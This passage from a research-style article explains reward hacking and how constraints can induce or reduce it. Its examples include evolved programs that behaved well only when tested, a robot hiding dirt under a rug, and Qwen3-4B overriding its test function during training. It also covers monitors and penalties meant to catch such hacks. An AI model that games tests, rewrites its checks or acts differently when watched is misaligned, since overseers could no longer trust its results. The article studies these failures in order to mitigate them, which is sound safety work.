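The search also differed from ordinary training by storing the best gait for each combination separately. Elbow-walking therefore didn't replace any ordinary gait, as it might have if the search had kept only one gait.

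### Disabled parts and hidden behaviour

In another experiment with evolved robots, the search looked for ways a robot arm could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible, and found that the arm could grasp the box. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, expecting the arm to do little more than push the box around. The search found a way to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper's fingers open and lodged between them.

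The two experiments allow a rare comparison with and without the restriction. They support the idea that blocking a normal method can lead an optimiser to an unusual one, but the arm still did what the fitness measure rewarded. The result undermined the researchers' attempt to study an arm that couldn't grip.

In another case, a software change accidentally disabled the main motor of a simulated arm that had to reach a target in mid-air. Evolution took five times as long as before to produce a solution, in which the arm swung its elbow quickly enough to turn the whole robot. The arm still reached the target, so the constraint made the task harder without inducing reward hacking.

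A clearer exploit came from GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software through artificial evolution. Its repaired programs had a limit on processor time, so it produced programs that slept forever, which used almost no processor time but didn't do their job. This was a case of gaming the constraint itself, because the limit measured only computation, and the designers also needed the programs to finish.

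These cases show what optimisers can find, but not how often they find it. Lehman and colleagues chose their examples from 90 submissions for being surprising, and Dharna and colleagues chose the 26 cases in their later collection for similar reasons. Neither collection reports how many constrained searches worked as intended.

One of Lehman and colleagues' examples is especially close to CycleGAN, because a rule made it useful to hide information. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, he tested it in a separate environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant at first, then began to rise again.

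The test environment always gave the programs the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. The fixed inputs were a side channel that revealed when a program was being tested. Before Ofria introduced the test, a program would have gained nothing by stopping when it received those inputs.

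Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as those in the main environment, but this didn't fully solve the problem, because some programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally stopped this by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

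## When constraints reduce reward hacking

Ofria's final rule was itself a constraint, and it worked where his earlier test had failed. Constraints reduce reward hacking when they hinder exploits more than they hinder the intended task. There is also a theoretical argument that designers need some restriction on a model's behaviour, because a proxy reward is almost never safe to optimise without one.

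### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Writing J₁ and J₂ for a policy's average total reward under each function, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The proxy and true reward functions are *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

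Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms together, which the owner would prefer. If each policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it omits only the kitchen, which is worth no more than either room it rewards.

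This protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. The second gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy gives the worse policy the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or if both rank all policies identically. The proof is short when a policy can choose a course of action at random and then stick to it:

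1. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both.
2. A mixture follows the best policy with probability m and the worst one otherwise. As m rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's average reward rises steadily from the lowest value to the highest under both functions.
3. Any other policy therefore ties with one mixture on the first reward and with one mixture on the second. If those mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the rewards are hackable.
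4. In an unhackable pair, the two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

A harder proof covers policies that choose each action afresh from the current situation.

Given this result, restricting the set of policies is a possible remedy, because the proxy and the true reward can rank two policies in opposite orders only if both policies are available. But Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds under some natural restrictions, such as allowing only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still contain at least one policy along with every slight variation on it, which is enough for the proof to work. If the set is finite and contains at least two policies that behave differently, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy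 that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

A hard constraint only removes policies, so it can't make an unhackable pair of rewards hackable. It can still induce hacking when the rewards are already hackable, because hackability depends on whether a badly ranked pair of policies exists, while training depends on which policies score best. In the pair-counting task, the rewards are already hackable under the forty-minute budget, because the exploit scores 0.6 and an honest attempt that stops at twenty minutes scores 0.4. Cutting the budget creates no new badly ranked pair, but it removes the honest policy that scored 0.8, which had made the exploit a poor choice.

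A useful restriction must therefore remove exploits and keep the good honest policies, but the theorem doesn't identify either. The theorem also sets a very strict standard. Skalse and colleagues note that hackable rewards often cause no hacking in practice, since training may never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly.

### Limits on how often something happens

A *constrained Markov decision process* is one way to restrict the set of policies. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its situations, its actions, the chance of each new situation after each action, and the rewards. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit. With one cost, the agent must maximise its average reward J_R(π) while keeping its average cost J_C(π) at or below a limit d. If the cost counts how often the agent uses an exploit, the limit directly restricts that use.

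Training usually enforces the limit with dual ascent, which changes the multiplier after every round to

λ ← max(0, λ + η[J_C(π) − d])

where η is a step size. The agent then trains on its reward minus λ times the cost. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set each cost to 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, so that the limit is simply a frequency. Suppose a game character may spend at most 1% of its time on lava and η is 10. In a round where it spends 5% of its time there, λ rises by 0.4. In a round where it avoids lava completely, λ falls by 0.1.

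*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) points out that this is an *integral* control rule, so the multiplier adds up past violations. It can therefore stay high long after the agent has begun to comply. Ten rounds at 5% would raise λ from 0 to 4, and bringing it back to 0 would take forty rounds with no lava.

The advantage over a fixed penalty is that the designer doesn't have to guess the penalty's size. Roy and colleagues tested how hard that guess is by training a character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, every size produced an agent that complied, and many of these agents also navigated well. With two requirements, only 2 of 49 combinations produced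 an agent that complied and performed well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did. Penalties that were too small had no effect, and those that were too large distracted the agent from reaching the goal.

An automatic multiplier can destabilise training if the agent takes a long time to discover a required behaviour, because the multiplier keeps growing until the updates become too large. Roy and colleagues therefore scaled the multipliers and the weight on the main reward so that they added up to 1. With many constraints, this left almost no weight on the main task while the agent was still looking for a way to comply, so they added success at the main task as a further constraint. This gives the agent some incentive to do the main task, although an exploit that fakes success would also satisfy the added constraint.

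### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) deliberately includes an exploit, unlike Roy and colleagues' experiments, which concern how to specify behaviour. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one piece at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty, so covered cells count as clean. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

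Osei trained one agent on the sensor's reward alone. A second agent received the same reward but lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended.

| Final policy | Sensor reward only | Penalty and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| True reward (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The proxy reward alone would not have revealed any difference between the agents. The penalty works because of an identity that Osei proves for this environment. Every piece of dirt that stops looking dirty has been covered, delivered or picked up and never delivered, so

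proxy = true + cost

where each term is a total over the episode, and proxy counts only the improvement since the start. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the agent's reward is proxy − λ × cost, which equals true + (1 − λ) × cost. Below λ = 1, covering dirt still earns something. At λ = 1, the agent is in effect training on the true reward, and at Osei's setting of 2, each covered piece costs it a point. (This leaves out a small extra reward for moving towards the dirt or the bin, which doesn't change the best policy.)

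That is also the main limit of the experiment. A designer who can write down a cost with this property can calculate the true reward, and so would rarely need a proxy. Osei already knew about both exploits when writing the cost. A strict cap on the cost would guarantee that the true reward is at least the proxy minus the cap, but a robot that does nothing would also meet that guarantee.

The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect either. The second agent trained for 800 episodes rather than 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each of its training batches. Osei added the demonstrations because covering dirt takes one action, whereas delivering it takes a long sequence that random exploration rarely completes. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. The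 penalty alone therefore wasn't enough when honest successes were too rare to learn from.

The result comes from one layout, and some of the figures don't agree. Osei writes that the second agent abandoned no dirt, but the paper's tally gives that agent a cost of 1, which can only be a piece it was still carrying at the end. The first agent's proxy reward of 23 means that three cells stopped looking dirty, but the tally accounts for only two.

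### A constraint learned from an expert

A designer may not know the exploit in advance. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn the missing constraint from an expert who respects it. Their agent is supposed to travel clockwise around a track, and gets 3 points whenever it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar. Without a constraint, it steps on and off one marked tile, which earns 3 points every two moves. This earns more than going round the track if the marked tiles are more than two moves apart, and in this environment it did earn more than the expert.

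The method alternates between training an agent under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to forbid moves that the agent makes and the expert avoids. A further term in the objective discourages unnecessary prohibitions.

Anwar and colleagues counted each attempt to move anticlockwise as a violation and measured true reward as 12 points per completed lap. True reward rose during training and violations fell, though the results appear only as curves averaged over three runs, without stated values. The constraint suits this task unusually well, because banning anticlockwise movement makes the exploit impossible without reducing the reward an agent can earn by completing laps as intended.

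The exploit is easy to reproduce. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a similar track and reports that an agent trained only on the proxy finds the back-and-forth trick by itself. The researchers got ten well-behaved agents by training them on the true reward.

Learning a constraint requires an expert who can already do the task within it, which shows that the constraint is feasible. But the learned constraint can be too broad. In a test with a walking robot, it also ruled out permitted moves that were close to forbidden ones. If an expert used only one of several legitimate methods, the procedure might ban the others and make the intended task harder.

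### Staying close to the starting model

Another common restriction limits how far training can move a model from where it began. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model trains on those predictions. The *reward model* makes mistakes, and an answer that exploits one can score highly without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the *Kullback-Leibler* (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

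D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and the sum covers every possible answer y. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence.

The effect on an exploit follows from the two-strategy policy used earlier. Suppose the starting model uses the exploit with probability q_e and works honestly with probability q_h. Setting the derivative of the penalised reward to zero gives

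p_e/p_h = (q_e/q_h) × exp[(r_e − r_h)/β]

Under the best policy, the odds of the exploit are therefore its starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends on how much more reward it earns than honest work. The table shows this for an exploit that starts at 0.1% of attempts in the pair-counting task. The exploit earns 0.2 more than honest work with the twenty-minute budget, and 0.6 more if the budget is so tight that honest work earns nothing.

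| Strength of KL penalty, β | Final hack rate, lead of 0.2 | Final hack rate, lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 99% |

A KL penalty can suppress an exploit that scores slightly better than honest work if the starting model rarely uses that exploit. But if the designer then tightens another constraint, the same penalty may be too weak. The penalty also suppresses honest methods that the starting model rarely uses, so it favours honest work only if the starting model already does that work much more often than it hacks.

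### Extreme errors in the reward

The two-strategy calculation assumes that the exploit's lead has a fixed size, but a reward model could also make a few enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as an answer's true value plus an error, and examines how common very large errors are. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of an error falls at least exponentially as its size increases. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, it falls more slowly, so extreme errors are more common.

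They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average reward, however high, while staying as close to the starting model as the designer likes and being no more useful than it. To see how, suppose the model gives an answer with reward t in a fraction 10/t of cases and otherwise behaves as before. This adds about 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL cost depends on how often the starting model already gave such answers:

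| Chance of a reward above t at the start | t | How often the new policy gives such an answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |

As the model picks rarer and more extreme answers, the KL penalty falls towards zero with the heavy tail but stays close to 10 with the light tail, so it still discourages those answers in the light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues also prove that gradually relaxing the KL penalty makes the best policy more and more useful when the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true value, and that value has no upper limit.

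Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, which suggested that reward models of that time were too. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13. But these were small models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the reward models developers use now. The reassuring theorem also requires a reward model's errors to be independent of an answer's quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubted that real errors are.

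A reward with an upper limit prevents this kind of failure. Most rewards based on tests have such a limit, including the coding task's reward, which is always 0 or 1. The limit does not prevent ordinary exploits such as the lookup table, which earn the same reward of 1 as a correct program.

### Penalising hacks during training

The best recent evidence on constraints aimed at exploits comes from experiments with Qwen3-4B, a language model far larger than the gridworld agents. Researchers trained it with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They told the model in the prompt that run_tests() would check its solution, and the model could override that function by defining its own. They counted a response as a hack if it passed only the model's own tests.

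Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run. After 200 steps, the model hacked in about 79% of evaluations, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but also overrode the tests. A copy trained without the loophole hacked in about 0% of evaluations.

The team then tried three remedies, running each version three times. The first gave flagged responses a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution. The second, *screening*, left flagged responses out of the update. The third, *inoculation prompting*, used an instruction during training that presented hacking as desired behavior, then removed it for the test. The team hoped the model would learn to hack only when told to.

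| Remedy | Hacking after training | Coding performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | – |
| Penalty, perfect monitor | About 0% | Better than the copy trained without the loophole |
| Screening, perfect monitor | 0.9% | Better than the copy trained without the loophole |
| Penalty, 90% accurate monitor | 15% on average, from one run in three | Lower than with a perfect monitor |
| Screening, language-model judge | Hacking took over in two runs of three | Much lower |
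| Inoculation prompting | From low to nearly complete, depending on the run | Lowest with the most protective prompt |

The perfect monitor compared each response with the full set of correct tests, which designers of real training tasks often don't have. Still, the result shows that removing the exploit's reward doesn't necessarily harm honest learning.

GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why penalties worked better than screening. Suppose one of eight attempts is a hack and one of the seven honest attempts succeeds. With the penalty, the hack earns 0 and its advantage is about −0.38, so the update makes it less likely, whereas with screening the hack has no effect on the update. Screening also left in the correct solutions that overrode the tests, so training could still reinforce overriding them.

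How large the penalty must be depends on how hard the task is. Let a be the monitor's accuracy, which is the same for hacks and honest attempts, and P the penalty. A hack that always passes earns 1 − aP on average, and honest work earns r_h − (1 − a)P, because the monitor sometimes flags it by mistake. Honest work scores better only if

P > (1 − r_h)/(2a − 1)

With a 90% accurate monitor, a penalty of 0.63 is enough to deter hacking when honest attempts succeed half the time. If a constraint cuts their success rate to 5%, the penalty has to exceed 1.19. A penalty equal to the reward would therefore stop working once the constraint was added. The researchers saw a similar failure in one run with the 90% accurate monitor, where hacks that escaped the penalty raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all responses.

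The formula is only a rough guide. A language-model judge that was right about half the time during training still gave some protection when the team used it to set penalties, probably because it caught most hacks and its errors were mainly false alarms. The false alarms also made the model worse at coding. Most runs either suppressed hacking or failed badly, so three runs per version are too few to give precise rates.

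### Rules for adding a constraint

These results and the earlier calculations suggest four rules for adding a constraint without inducing reward hacking. Researchers have not directly tested any of the rules by training with and without it under the same constraint and comparing hack rates.

The designer should first check that an honest solution can meet the requirement, since otherwise only an exploit can earn the reward. One worked solution is enough to prove this. Failed attempts don't prove that the requirement is impossible, because a model that fails 64 times out of 64 could still have a true success rate as high as 4.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). It is easy to set an impossible requirement by accident. Anwar and colleagues' learned constraint gives every move a cost above zero, so they note that a limit of exactly zero would rule out every policy, and they usually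 set it to about 0.01. The evidence that impossible requirements lead to cheating comes mainly from models that had already been trained. Whether removing such requirements from training lowers the hack rate remains untested.

The second rule is to tighten the constraint gradually. A designer could tighten the limit until the success rate halves, wait for the model to recover by learning better methods, and then tighten it again. If the success rate falls from 50% to 25%, the chance that all seven honest attempts in a group fail rises only to 13%, compared with 70% at a success rate of 5%, so an exploit would rarely be the only attempt that earns a reward. This can help only if honest work still scores best at the final limit; otherwise, it delays the switch to the exploit. The rule is untested, and the nearest evidence is discouraging, since Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems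 first led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. But they changed the order of different problems rather than gradually tightening a limit on one set.

Rewarding accurate reports of failure gives the model an alternative to cheating when a requirement is impossible. In a group of eight attempts where an undetected exploit would otherwise earn the only reward, one correct report worth 0.7 lowers the exploit's advantage from 2.65 to 2.10 and gets an advantage of 1.30. Training then reinforces both behaviors, though it reinforces the exploit less than before. Giving models the option to stop greatly reduced cheating by two OpenAI models on contradictory tests, but that experiment involved no training. Rewarding reports of failure also doesn't help with problems that are hard but possible, because such a report would be false.

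Finally, the designer should close known exploits before tightening the constraint. There is good evidence that closing exploits works: penalties with an accurate monitor worked for Qwen3-4B during training, and a hardened environment worked for the finished models in Thaman's benchmark. The advice to close them first is an untested inference from the two-strategy policy. If the exploit makes up 1% of attempts when the designer closes it, training continues to favour honest work. If the designer waits until it makes up 99%, and honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, only about 3% of groups of eight attempts will contain an honest success to learn from. The designer can close only the exploits that someone has found, so the model may still turn to the nearest unblocked strategy.
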